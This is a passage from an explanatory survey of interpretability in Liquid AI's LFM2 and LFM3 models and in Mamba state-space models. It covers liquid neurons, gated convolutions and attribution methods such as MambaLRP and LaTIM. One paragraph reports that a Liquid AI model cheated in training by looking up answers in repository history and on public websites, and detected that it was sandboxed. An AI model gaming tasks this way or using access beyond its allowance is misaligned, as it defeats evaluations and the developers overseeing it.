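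If much of a prediction passes through the remainder, the labelled concepts explain only part of it. A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, also raises the objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have little effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' result on harmful outputs is evidence against this, because changing the concepts changed what the model wrote.

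An outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), was less favourable. It covered Steerling-8B and an ordinary transformer, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers used Steerling-8B's built-in controls to replace its predicted concept values with their own. They concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

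## What Liquid AI's billion-parameter models are made of

A general-purpose language model can't be as small as the driving controller or have as narrow a task, but it might be able to use the liquid neuron. Liquid AI's founders spent years trying to make the neuron work at a larger scale, though the company's current models don't contain it.

### Why liquid neurons are hard to scale

State-space models can be trained on trillions of tokens because a computer can regroup their linear updates. Suppose one step turns the state x into 0.5x + 1, and the next multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 2. Together they turn x into 0.4x + 2.8, which is a single step of the same form. The computer can calculate this combined step without the value of x. It can therefore merge all the steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 steps.

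A liquid network applies nonlinear functions to its state at every step. Because of this nonlinearity, two steps can't be combined into a single step of the same kind, so the computer has to finish each step before starting the next.

The closed-form version (CfC) only partly solves this. Its formula removes the solver, but each new state still depends nonlinearly on the last one, so a CfC layer needs 4,000 sequential steps to read a text of 4,000 tokens. This makes training and reading prompts slower. It matters less when a model is writing, because chatbots usually produce one token at a time.

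In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani first said that the formula would allow billions of neurons. When the host asked how far the original approach had scaled, he gave lower figures, saying that it could now reach hundreds of thousands of neurons, or perhaps one to ten million, but that "you still have to compute the models sequentially". He added that Liquid AI is researching faster ways to do this.

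He also argued that the larger a network is, the less structure engineers should build into it. In his view, transformers work well with trillions of parameters because they are mostly plain matrix multiplication, while feedback and nested nonlinearities help mainly in smaller, specialised networks. If he is right, the liquid neuron is best suited to small networks like those its developers tested it in, and faster computing wouldn't necessarily make it a good choice for large ones.

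Linear updates also have a drawback. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) examines tasks in which a model must track a changing situation, such as the order of five cups after a series of swaps. A recurrent network with a fixed number of layers can do this for a sequence of any length, while transformers, Mamba and S4 (an earlier state-space model) need more layers as the sequence grows. One remedy is to let the input fully determine how the old state is carried forward. The paper credits this approach to Liquid-S4, a linear descendant of the liquid neuron.

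### Liquid-S4 and the first foundation models

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Structural State-Space Models*, set out to combine the liquid neuron's response to its input with the speed of S4. In S4, the state x changes according to dx/dt = Kx + B·I, where I is the input and K and B are fixed after training. Liquid-S4 changes this to

dx/dt = (K + B·I)x + B·I

The input now affects how the state evolves as well as pushing it up or down. This is the equation of a dynamic causal model in which B is also used as C. Liquid-S4 therefore has exactly this form, which the original liquid neuron only resembles.

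For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and updates in discrete steps, K is 0.5, B is 1, and the inputs are 2 and then 3. S4 ends at 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4. Liquid-S4 ends at (0.5 + 3) × 2 + 3 = 10, and the extra 6 is the product of the two inputs.

A sequence of 100 inputs produces 4,950 such products from pairs and 161,700 from triples, so Hasani and colleagues kept only products of up to a chosen number of inputs. In the version they used for their main benchmark, they simplified further by replacing K with 1 (strictly, the identity matrix) in the product terms. A product's weight then no longer depends on how long ago the inputs arrived, so this part of the model has no time constant to read.

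The linear equation also lacks the liquid neuron's guarantee of stability, which depended on the function f being bounded. For example, if K is −1, B is 0.5 and the input stays at 3, the state's coefficient is +0.5 and the state grows without limit.

Liquid-S4 averaged 87.32% accuracy on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, and 96.78% at recognising spoken commands, with 30% fewer parameters than S4. These scores don't measure whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

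Liquid AI didn't list the layers of its first foundation models when it announced them in September 2024. It described the core components as "adaptive linear operators whose actions are determined by inputs", with some weights shared between layers. If that description covers every layer, even the first Liquid Foundation Models had no liquid neurons of the original kind.

Two months later, Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, set out the theory behind this description. They treat a layer as a weighted sum over tokens, with weights that the layer computes from the text itself:

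output at position i = sum over positions j of T(i, j) × input at position j

The formula for T determines the type of layer. Attention, state-space layers and gated convolutions all fit the framework, but the original liquid neuron doesn't, because the state must update linearly.

STAR is an automated search over designs of this kind. It encodes each design as a string of numbers, trains a small model for each string, and then recombines and mutates the best strings to produce the next generation. The main runs had 18 generations of 16 designs each, with models of about 125 million parameters. Each design's score combined perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text), the number of parameters, and the size of the cache that stores information about earlier tokens.

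One design, scaled up to 1.1 billion parameters, scored 59.0% on a set of standard tests, matching a hybrid of Mamba and attention while using a cache 37% smaller than the hybrid's. A transformer scored 57.4%. In the run that optimised quality and size, the search favoured short gated convolutions, certain forms of attention and a recurrent layer. The convolutions and attention became the basis of LFM2.

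### The search that produced LFM2

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new architecture search that the company ran for LFM2, aimed at phones and laptops. The candidate layers included two versions of liquid neurons, the closed-form CfC and the linear Liquid-S4, along with S4, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, several forms of attention, and short convolutions on their own.

The engineers scored each candidate in three ways:

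- Quality was performance on more than 50 internal tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, use of software tools and other skills.
- Latency was how long the model took to start responding and to produce each further token.
- Memory was peak use while handling texts of about 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Liquid AI measured the speed and memory use of candidate designs on a Samsung phone and a laptop with an AMD processor, and discarded those that exceeded set limits. It had stopped using perplexity and cache size to judge designs because these measures didn't reliably predict test scores or performance on a device.

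The search criteria didn't include interpretability, so a CfC layer would have scored no higher for being easier to understand than a convolution. The result is therefore evidence about efficiency and doesn't count against the claim that liquid neurons are readable.

The winning design at every model size used short gated convolutions in most layers and attention in the rest. Adding state-space layers or linear attention (a cheaper� relative of attention) didn't improve overall quality and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. In *Flipping the Script*, Lechner, now Liquid AI's chief technology officer, says that removing the convolutions significantly lowered some test scores, while adding more attention slowed the model without a meaningful gain. He also says that the search began with a transformer similar to Meta's Llama 3. In practice, LFM2 is a modified transformer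 in which convolutions have replaced most of the attention, although Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* traces the model back to the liquid time-constant network.

### Inside a gated short convolution

Each token reaches a layer as a list of numbers, h. The convolution block processes the list in four steps:

(B, C, v) = Linear(h)

y = B × v

z = Conv(y)

output = Linear(C × z)

The first step computes three lists from h, called B, C and v, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of h. B and C here are unrelated to the coefficients of the causal model. The second step multiplies v by the input gate, B, entry by entry. The third mixes each entry with the same entry for the tokens just before it, using fixed weights called a kernel. The fourth multiplies the result by the output gate, C, and mixes the entries.

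For example, a kernel that covers three tokens might weight a single entry by 0.5 at the current token, 0.3 at the one before and 0.2 at the one before that, with an output gate of 2.

| Token | v | Input gate | y | Kernel weight | Contribution after output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two back | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Current | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

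The gated result is 2.8, and a person can see exactly how much each token contributed. The calculation is simpler than in a liquid neuron, whose state blends all its earlier inputs. But the entry has no label, and the block's last step mixes it with thousands of others. The gates are also harder to interpret than an LSTM's because they are plain weighted sums that can be negative or greater than 1, so they don't represent the fraction of a signal that gets through.

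LFM2-1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, has 16 layers. Ten use these convolutions, with kernels covering three tokens. The other six use grouped-query attention, in which several attention operations share stored records to save memory. As in a transformer, every layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each token's list has 2,048 entries.

These published sizes imply that about 69% of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, 14% in the convolution blocks and 5% in attention. Most of the rest are in the table that converts tokens into numbers. The convolution kernels have only 61,440 parameters, about 0.005% of the total. So even if someone explained every convolution, most of the model would remain unexplained, and that remainder consists of components that ordinary transformers also have.

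### From LFM2 to LFM3

Liquid AI has kept this combination in larger models. Its largest current model, announced in *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) on 13 October, has 24 billion parameters in 40 layers. Its mixture-of-experts layers each contain 64 alternative feed-forward networks and run only four of them for each token, so about two billion parameters are active at a time. The company trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, then trained it further on selected data.

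LFM3 followed on 27 October 2026 and changed the layout more. Liquid AI repeated its search on 14 combinations of devices and software and tried replacing some convolutions with other layers. Sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited number of recent tokens (256 in LFM3), gave the best balance of quality and speed. The announcement doesn't name the other layers that Liquid AI tried.

| Model | Layers | Convolution | Sliding-window attention | Global attention | Tokens per kernel |
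|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 16 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 24 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 24 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Some form of attention is now in 46% of the layers, up from 38% in LFM2-1.2B. The layout affects how far information can travel through the model, but none of these layers has a liquid neuron's evolving state.

LFM3 also adds a gate to each attention head (one of the attention operations that run side by side in a layer). The gate multiplies the head's output by a value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 shows that the head is contributing almost nothing at that point, which could help someone studying the model. Liquid AI added the gate for other reasons, saying it can make training more stable and help compress the model.

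### The gate as the surviving liquid idea

Hasani maintains that the liquid idea has survived. He told The Cognitive Revolution that its essential element was always input dependence, meaning that the input changes how the network processes information. By his account, his team found this in biology, applied it to state-space models with Liquid-S4 more than a year before Mamba made it popular, and then applied it to convolutions. He says the gate matters most during training, because the network then learns both a set of fixed weights and how to respond to its input.

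Gated convolutions do resemble the liquid equation, in which f depends on the input and multiplies the state. Their B and C also depend on the input, and they multiply the signal. Hugging Face's *LFM2* documentation similarly describes the design as linear operations modified by input-dependent gates. Liquid-S4 also predates Mamba, as Hasani says.

But gates are older than liquid networks, and LSTMs had them in the 1990s. In its launch post for LFM2, Liquid AI describes the gates in liquid networks as a continuous-time generalisation of those in earlier recurrent networks. Gated convolution also predates the first liquid papers. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2017 example, a language model by Dauphin and colleagues. According to the technical report, LFM2's block is also closely related to components of Mamba and other recent designs.

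Input dependence also doesn't set Liquid AI's models apart from transformers. Attention has it too, as Hasani acknowledges, because the weights in its sum come from the text. If input dependence makes a network liquid, then transformers are liquid. Since both kinds of network have it, it can't be what makes one easier to interpret than the other.

In a liquid neuron, the input changes how fast old information fades. In a gated convolution, the input instead controls gates that set how much of a token's signal enters and leaves the block, while the kernel fixes how the signal fades. With the kernel above, a token's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2 and then to zero, whatever the text.

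### What became of each claimed advantage

The developers' case for interpretability rested on networks with few neurons, sparse wiring, readable time constants and a causal form.

Liquid AI's models no longer have a small number of neurons. LFM2-1.2B's feed-forward networks alone have about 131,000 hidden units, nearly 7,000 times as many as the driving controller has neurons. Liquid AI's models are small compared with the largest chatbots, which makes experiments on them cheaper, but even the smallest LFM2.5 model has 230 million parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as the whole driving system, including its image network.

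Most of the wiring is dense. The first step of each convolution block in LFM2-1.2B connects all 2,048 entries to all 6,144 outputs. The convolution itself is sparse, because each entry mixes only with the same entry for neighbouring tokens, but the dense steps on either side mix different entries together. The mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way, because they skip most experts for any one token. A researcher can list the experts that ran, but each one is a dense network, and the list doesn't show what they computed.

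The convolution block has no equivalent of the liquid neuron's variable time constant. A person can read the block's kernel instead, which is easier because the kernel never changes. LFM2-1.2B has 20,480 sets of three kernel weights. They show how each block combines neighbouring tokens, but not whether the model is retaining information or reacting quickly, which the time constant was supposed to reveal.

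By the developers' own definition, the models also lack the causal form. Vorbach and colleagues required that an input be able to change both the network's state and the coupling within that state. The only state in a three-token convolution is the last two values of y. At each step, the newer value moves into the older one's place, and no input can change that rule, so the coefficient for changes in coupling is zero. Like transformers, the models are still causal in the engineer's sense that no output depends on later inputs.

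Liquid AI's models may be easier to interpret than more elaborate hybrids because they are simpler. In LFM2, information can pass between tokens only through attention or a short convolution, and a researcher can calculate each token's direct contribution to either. A transformer is simpler still, because it passes information between tokens only through attention. LFM2's simplicity is a by-product of a search for speed on phones.

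### What the company now claims and discloses

On a research page that was still online in 2026, Liquid AI describes liquid neural networks as "causal and interpretable", citing the drone studies of 2021 and 2023. It is no longer clear that this claim applies to the company's products. The LFM2 technical report says that liquid time-constant networks perform well while "maintaining interpretability", and that they inspired LFM2. It doesn't say that LFM2 is interpretable, although a reader could easily get that impression.

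Liquid AI's product pages emphasise features other than interpretability. The model card *LFM2 2.6B* lists speed, performance, the new architecture and flexible deployment as key features. The LFM3 announcement highlights capability for the model's size, support for images and sound, low memory use, long inputs and easy customisation. On its "About" page, Liquid AI says it aims for AI that is "highly aligned, and trustworthy". It also tells staff there to favour "mechanisms whose behavior can be inspected over black-box shortcuts", but presents this as one of the company's working values, not as a description of its models.

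While training specialised versions of LFM2.5-24B-A2B, Liquid AI found the model cheating by looking up answers in a code repository's history and on public websites. The model also detected that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Liquid AI tightened the sandboxes in response. It wrote that the behaviour looked emergent but that similar patterns in the training data might explain it. Inspecting the model to find the mechanism behind the behaviour could help show which explanation is right.

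Outsiders can investigate such questions because Liquid AI has published the weights of LFM2, LFM2.5-24B-A2B and LFM3. For the two newer models, it released versions from before and after the final training stages, so researchers can compare them. LFM2's licence allows free use for research and for companies with less than $10 million in revenue.

The company discloses less about the training data. It says the main LFM2 models learned from about 75% English text, 20% text in other languages and 5% code, taken from the web and licensed sources. For the later stage of training on example conversations and tasks, it gives a breakdown by category and says which categories are proprietary. Outsiders can't tell from these percentages whether a particular document was in the data. LFM2 also learned to imitate the predictions of an internal model, LFM1-7B, so some of its behaviour may come from a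 model that outsiders can't examine.

The LFM2 technical report names the layer types the engineers tried in their search but gives no scores for the rejected designs, so it isn't clear whether CfC layers lost on quality, speed or memory, or by how much. Publishing those scores, along with small trained models of each type, would let researchers test whether the liquid versions were easier to interpret than the convolutions that replaced them.

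## Tracing the influence of earlier tokens in state-space models

Liquid AI's engineers tried state-space layers when designing LFM2 and left them out, but other developers build language models on them. Unlike LFM2's convolutions, these layers have a memory that fades at a speed set by the input. The memory's update is also linear, so a researcher can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a later output.

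### Unrolling the recurrence

A state-space layer handles each channel (one entry in a token's list of numbers) separately. At token t, a channel follows

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input, h_t its hidden state and y_t its output, and the letters have different meanings than in earlier sections. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t how much of the new input is added, and C_t how the layer computes its output from the state. S4 learns all three in training and then uses the same values for every token, while Mamba computes new values from each token.

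If the state starts empty, substituting each step into the next gives, for the third token,

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

The state is a sum with one term for each token so far. In general, the weight of token j in the output at token t is

weight(t, j) = C_t × A_t × A_(t−1) × … × A_(j+1) × B_j

Suppose that the state is a single number and that B and C are 1. If the decay A is 0.9 at every step, a token's influence falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original value after ten steps. If the decay is 0.01 at one of those steps instead, only about 0.4% is left, so a single token can nearly erase the influence of all the tokens before it.

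Mamba calculates the decay from a step size, Δ, which depends on the token: A_t = e^(−aΔ_t), where a is a trained positive number. If a is 1, a step size of 0.105 gives a decay of 0.9, and a step size of 4.6 gives 0.01. B_t is proportional to Δ_t, so a token that clears the memory also tends to add strongly to it.

This is similar to a liquid neuron's time constant. The memory's time constant is 1/(aΔ), or about 9.5 tokens in the slow case and 0.2 in the fast one. Unlike a liquid neuron's, Mamba's time constant doesn't depend on the layer's own hidden state, so the sum is exact.

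In S4, an earlier token's weight depends only on its distance from the later token, so a researcher could use one table of weights for every text. In Mamba, the table is different for each text.

### Hidden attention

A transformer's attention layer also produces a weighted sum over earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the text. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) pointed out that Mamba's weights can be arranged in a table like a transformer's, with a row for each output and a column for each input. They called these tables hidden attention matrices and used them to apply transformer explanation methods to Mamba.

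Attention weights are positive and add up to 1 in each row because the transformer computes them with a function called softmax, while Mamba's weights can be negative and can have any sum. A transformer also compares two tokens directly, but Mamba's weight for the pair depends on every token between them, through the decays.

Mamba has far more of these matrices than a transformer. A transformer layer has one for each attention head. A Mamba layer has one for each of the N numbers in each channel's state, and these N matrices add up to one for the channel. In an example from Ali and colleagues, a small vision model based on Mamba has 384 channels per layer and a comparable transformer has three heads. If N is 16, each Mamba layer has 6,144 matrices, while each transformer layer has three. Even after summing within each channel, a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and 1,024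 channels per layer has 49,152 matrices for each text.

There are too many matrices to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues averaged them over the channels in each layer. They then combined the layers using attention rollout. This method adds 1 to each token's weight on itself, to represent the path that carries information past the layer unchanged, and then multiplies the layers' matrices together. A third method also uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to make the map specific to one answer.

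They tested the maps on image classifiers by removing pixels from each image and recording the model's accuracy. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when they remove the most relevant pixels first and slowly when they remove the least relevant first. The table shows average accuracy with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed.

| Method | Most relevant first: Mamba / transformer (lower is better) | Least relevant first: Mamba / transformer (higher is better) |
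|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 |
| With gradients | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 |

Mamba did better in two of the six comparisons. The researchers warn, with good reason, against using these scores to rank the two architectures. Mamba's accuracy was lower in most of the comparisons regardless of which pixels were removed first, which may mean only that the model performs poorly on images with blacked-out patches. They conclude only that Mamba's hidden weights are about as useful for making maps as a transformer's visible ones.

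### What the weights leave out

The hidden attention weights describe only the recurrence, or scan. Before the scan, a Mamba layer mixes each token with its neighbours through a short convolution and applies a nonlinear function called SiLU. After the scan, it multiplies the output by a gate, mixes the channels, and adds the result to a running total that becomes the next layer's input.

Because the convolution mixes each token with earlier ones, a weight on one position partly reflects the tokens before it. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers. On average, only about a third of the convolution's weight fell on the current position. They corrected their maps by reassigning credit to the neighbouring positions.

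The gate may matter even more. In a small experiment, the same team ran one video through the model while replacing some internal values with those from another video. When they replaced only the gates, the model predicted the other video's class in 88% of 40 pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they replaced the step sizes, B and C but not the gates, the figures were 2% and 0%. The scan still matters, because a gate can't move information between tokens, so the other video's gates must have depended on what earlier scans had gathered. But a map of the scan's weights alone would leave out the gates, which had the most influence on the predictions in this experiment.

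The weights also don't show how a token affects other tokens' weights. Suppose a full stop writes nothing into the state but has a decay factor near zero, which almost erases the existing state. It contributes nothing to the sum, but deleting it would restore the contributions of earlier tokens. The unrolled formula is exact for the given text, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the text changed.

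In later layers, such as the tenth, the numbers stored at a token's position already contain information from many other tokens, so a large weight on that position doesn't mean that the token itself mattered.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) brought most of the layer's other parts into the matrix and extended the method to RWKV and other gated recurrent networks. The paper reports that the fuller version outperformed the original on Mamba. Its results on the other networks were competitive with those of the best transformer explanation methods.

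### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even for transformers, whose attention weights can be read directly, researchers disagree about whether those weights explain the model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. If so, the weights can't be the only possible explanation of a prediction.

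Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights one text at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed, although a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts. They also found that the learned weights were more useful to a simpler model than the alternatives, so the learned weights carried information about the task. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Both teams ran their experiments on recurrent networks with an attention layer added, not on transformers.

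A token's contribution to the sum depends on its value as well as its weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. A map of the weights would highlight the first token, even though the second contributes more. Maps of Mamba's hidden weights can mislead in the same way.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge Jain and Wallace's objection but reply that people have still found attention useful for explaining transformers. That is a fair defence of the maps as a starting point, but it leaves them open to the same dispute in Mamba. The later methods try to avoid this dispute by tracing the earlier tokens' contributions directly.

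### MambaLRP: passing relevance backwards

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the model's score for an answer and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs. Its conservation rule requires these shares, called relevance, to add up to the same total at every layer.

A simple way to assign shares is to multiply each input by its gradient. This works for linear steps, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three parts of Mamba where it breaks the conservation rule:

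- The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal x, the output is x². For x = 3 the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18, so the relevance doubles. The researchers treat half of the output as a constant, which brings the total back to 9.
- SiLU multiplies x by a sigmoid of x. For x = 1 the output is 0.73, but the gradient times the input is 0.93. Treating the sigmoid as a constant fixes this.
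- In the scan, A, B and C depend on the input as well. The researchers treat them as constants too, which turns the layer into an ordinary linear recurrence for that one text.

With these changes, one forward and one backward pass through the model produce a complete map.

The team tested the method on an image classifier, Vim-S, and on language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, which they had trained further to classify film reviews, medical biographies, tweets and pairs of sentences. They removed parts of the input in order of relevance, as in the hidden attention tests, but recorded the model's score for its answer. The table shows the gap in this score between removing the least relevant parts first and removing the most relevant first, with a larger gap meaning a more faithful map.

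| Method | Film reviews, 2.8B | Medical biographies, 2.8B | Images, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |
| Relevance propagation without the three fixes | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| Hidden attention rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Integrated gradients (averaged along a path from a blank input) | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged over noisy copies) | −0.68 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
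| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

MambaLRP did best on every dataset. Its fix for the scan mattered most. Removing that fix lowered the score on images from 4.72 to 0.14, while removing the fix for the gate lowered it to 4.02 and removing the fix for SiLU lowered it to 4.62.

The maps also showed that one image classification relied partly on a Chinese watermark. In another test, the 130-million-parameter model mostly used the last few tokens when summarising documents of up to 8,192 tokens, but it sometimes used much earlier ones. When it gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, the map highlighted earlier dates in the text.

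Other teams have since found that MambaLRP beats the general-purpose methods on other Mamba-based vision models, so the result doesn't depend on the developers' tests. Whether MambaLRP beats newer methods designed for Mamba is less clear. Trędowicz and colleagues unroll the scan only at the position a video classifier uses for its prediction, which needs no backward pass. On a mid-sized VideoMamba model, their method identified the important frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets, but identified the important regions within frames less well on all three.

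They also found that MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest relevance in 67% of clips on one dataset, compared with about 6% expected by chance. VideoMamba scans the video in both directions, and the backward scan reaches the first frame last, just before the model produces its answer, so that frame's contribution has faded least. The researchers treat the first frame's high relevance as a bias in the method, and MambaLRP did produce the same slope on clips of pure noise. But the model itself may respond more to the frame whose contribution has faded least, and a faithful map should then show this.

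### Why adding up is not enough

Conservation guarantees that the shares add up to the total change, but not that each share is accurate. Suppose that two quantities are multiplied together, and that one rises from 1 to 2 while the other rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 1 to 6, an increase of 5. The first change alone would add 1 and the second alone would add 2. The other 2 come from the two changes together, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide them. Conservation allows shares of 2 and 3, which split this remainder equally, but also shares of 1 and 4, which assign all of it to the second change.

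Mamba contains many such products. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) splits the joint part equally, including for the step sizes, B and C, which MambaLRP treats as constants. The method explains why a model scores an image differently from a reference image, such as random noise. When Kakati and Puhan removed pixels and filled the gaps with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on a small VMamba model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on a larger one. When they filled the gaps with a blurred version of the image, the two methods scored about the same.

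They then changed the rules while keeping the totals exact. Under one alternative rule for passing relevance back through the memory, the new map's pixel ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original's. Using a black reference image instead of an average-coloured one lowered the correlation to 0.11.

In another test, with noise images as the reference, the method attributed 30% of the difference in score to the scans' memory. But when the researchers replaced the remembered state with the reference image's state throughout the network, the model's score rose by 29% of that difference. The 30% was a correct accounting of the difference, but using it to predict the effect of the replacement would have given the wrong direction. This is a reason to test explanations by changing the model's internal values as well as by deleting inputs.

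### LaTIM: adding up vectors

MambaLRP gives each input token a share of the final answer, but doesn't show how tokens affect one another within a layer. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits a layer's output at each token into a sum of vectors, one for each contributing token. Unlike the original hidden attention weights, these vectors include the effects of the convolution, the gate and the final mixing of channels. The simplest version of LaTIM measures a token's contribution by the length of its vector, so a large weight on a tiny value counts for little. Another version, ALTI, measures how much smaller the output would be without that vector. A third, ALTI-Logit, follows the contributions through all the layers to the predicted word.

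The SiLU function between the convolution and the scan makes it hard to separate the contributions of individual tokens. If two neighbouring tokens each supply 1, SiLU of the total is 1.76, but applying SiLU to each and adding the results gives 1.46. LaTIM uses the second calculation anyway, because the alternatives the researchers tried were less accurate. Their measure of the resulting error rose from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third.

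They first tested LaTIM on small models (13 million parameters) that they had trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should depend on the matching token in the original or one close to it, so the maps can be checked against known correct pairs. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if a map ranks all the correct pairs above all the others.

| Method | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
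|---|---|---|
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not available |

LaTIM did best on both models, by a wide margin on Mamba-2. For most of the methods, the researchers used the layer where they had seen copying. That choice suits methods that describe single layers, whereas MambaLRP describes the whole model.

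The choice of layer mattered in translation too. The researchers trained models with 130 million and 370 million parameters to translate into English, and checked whether each method linked the English words to the right German or French ones. On one German dataset with the smaller Mamba model, LaTIM's vector lengths had an error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.84 for hidden attention, using each method's best layer. When the researchers combined all the layers into one map, MambaLRP had an error rate of 0.50 and LaTIM 0.68, and MambaLRP did better in all six such comparisons. So LaTIM seems better for studying a single layer, and MambaLRP for finding which words led to an answer. These error rates don't quite measure faithfulness, though, since a model may choose an English word because of its neighbours in the sentence.

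LaTIM has helped diagnose mistakes. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model sometimes returned the wrong number when it had to find the one that went with a given key and other keys and numbers were nearby. LaTIM's map showed that the model hadn't focused consistently on the right key, which hidden attention didn't reveal.

### Controllability: influence on everything that follows

Control engineers study how far an input can steer a system. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) applies this idea to Mamba with an "Influence Score", which adds up the size of a token's weight in its own output and in every later one. Mabrok and Zafari calculate the scores backwards from the end of the text, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

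In the one-number example with a decay of 0.9, a token with ten others after it scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 6.9, while the last token scores 1. Early tokens therefore tend to score highly just because more text follows them.

The researchers calculated the score for three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Their six experiments varied factors such as the type of prompt, the position of key information and the number of typing errors. Average scores were 6 to 11 times as high in the last third of the layers as in the first third. Scores were also higher in the larger models, and highest in the one trained on more carefully filtered text. For reasoning prompts, for example, the average was 127 in the small model, 214 in the first large model and 292 in the one trained on the filtered text.

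This is much weaker evidence than the tests of MambaLRP and LaTIM. None of the experiments tests whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output more than removing low-scoring ones, and the paper reports no scores for rival methods. The comparisons between models and between layers are also doubtful because the score has no fixed scale. Doubling the output of every scan and halving the weights applied to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged but double every score.

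Some of the paper's claims also conflict. The abstract says that only the model trained on filtered text ranked content words above function words such as "the", but the results section says that all three models did. The paper also concludes that Mamba favours recent tokens, because prompts with the key information at the end had a higher average score (282 against 254 in one model). But an average over a whole prompt can't show which of its tokens were influential, and in the same experiment the prompt's tokens scored higher than the more recent tokens the model generated.

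### Is a linear memory easier to explain than attention?

The linear update makes earlier tokens' influence easier to trace than in older recurrent networks. Researchers had already adapted relevance propagation to LSTMs, but a scan's output splits exactly into one term per token, with no approximation until the signal leaves the scan. The scan's decays also show how quickly a channel loses earlier information.

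Unrolling Mamba gives researchers roughly what they start with in a transformer, so it offers no clear advantage. Once the attention weights are known, an attention layer's output is also an exact sum with one term per token. Researchers can get those weights without unrolling anything, there are far fewer of them than in Mamba, and no convolution or SiLU makes it less clear which token each term belongs to.

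Mapping the whole model is then difficult for both, because the map has to combine many layers with nonlinear steps between them. Trędowicz and colleagues found that a typical VideoMamba layer changed the running total by 24% of its length, and the first layer changed it by 97%. Changes that large make it risky to estimate a layer's effect from the gradient at a single point, so the team averaged the gradient over the whole change. They still describe their map of the full network as an estimate.

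There is little direct evidence comparing state-space models with transformers. The hidden attention tests come closest, but they were inconclusive. A better comparison would involve training a transformer and a Mamba model on the same copying task until they were equally accurate, applying the best available tracing method to each, and checking the resulting maps against the known answer and by deleting tokens.

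Small changes to the design might matter more than the choice between recurrence and attention. Pitorro and Treviso further trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model without the SiLU activation. The error in splitting up each layer's output fell to zero, and translation quality hardly changed. The model scored 83.3, compared with 83.6 for one that had the same extra training but kept SiLU.

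## Finding facts and circuits in Mamba by intervention

A map of earlier tokens' contributions describes one run of a model. Researchers find out which parts of the model produce an answer by changing something inside it and seeing whether the answer changes. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run.

### Patching one fact

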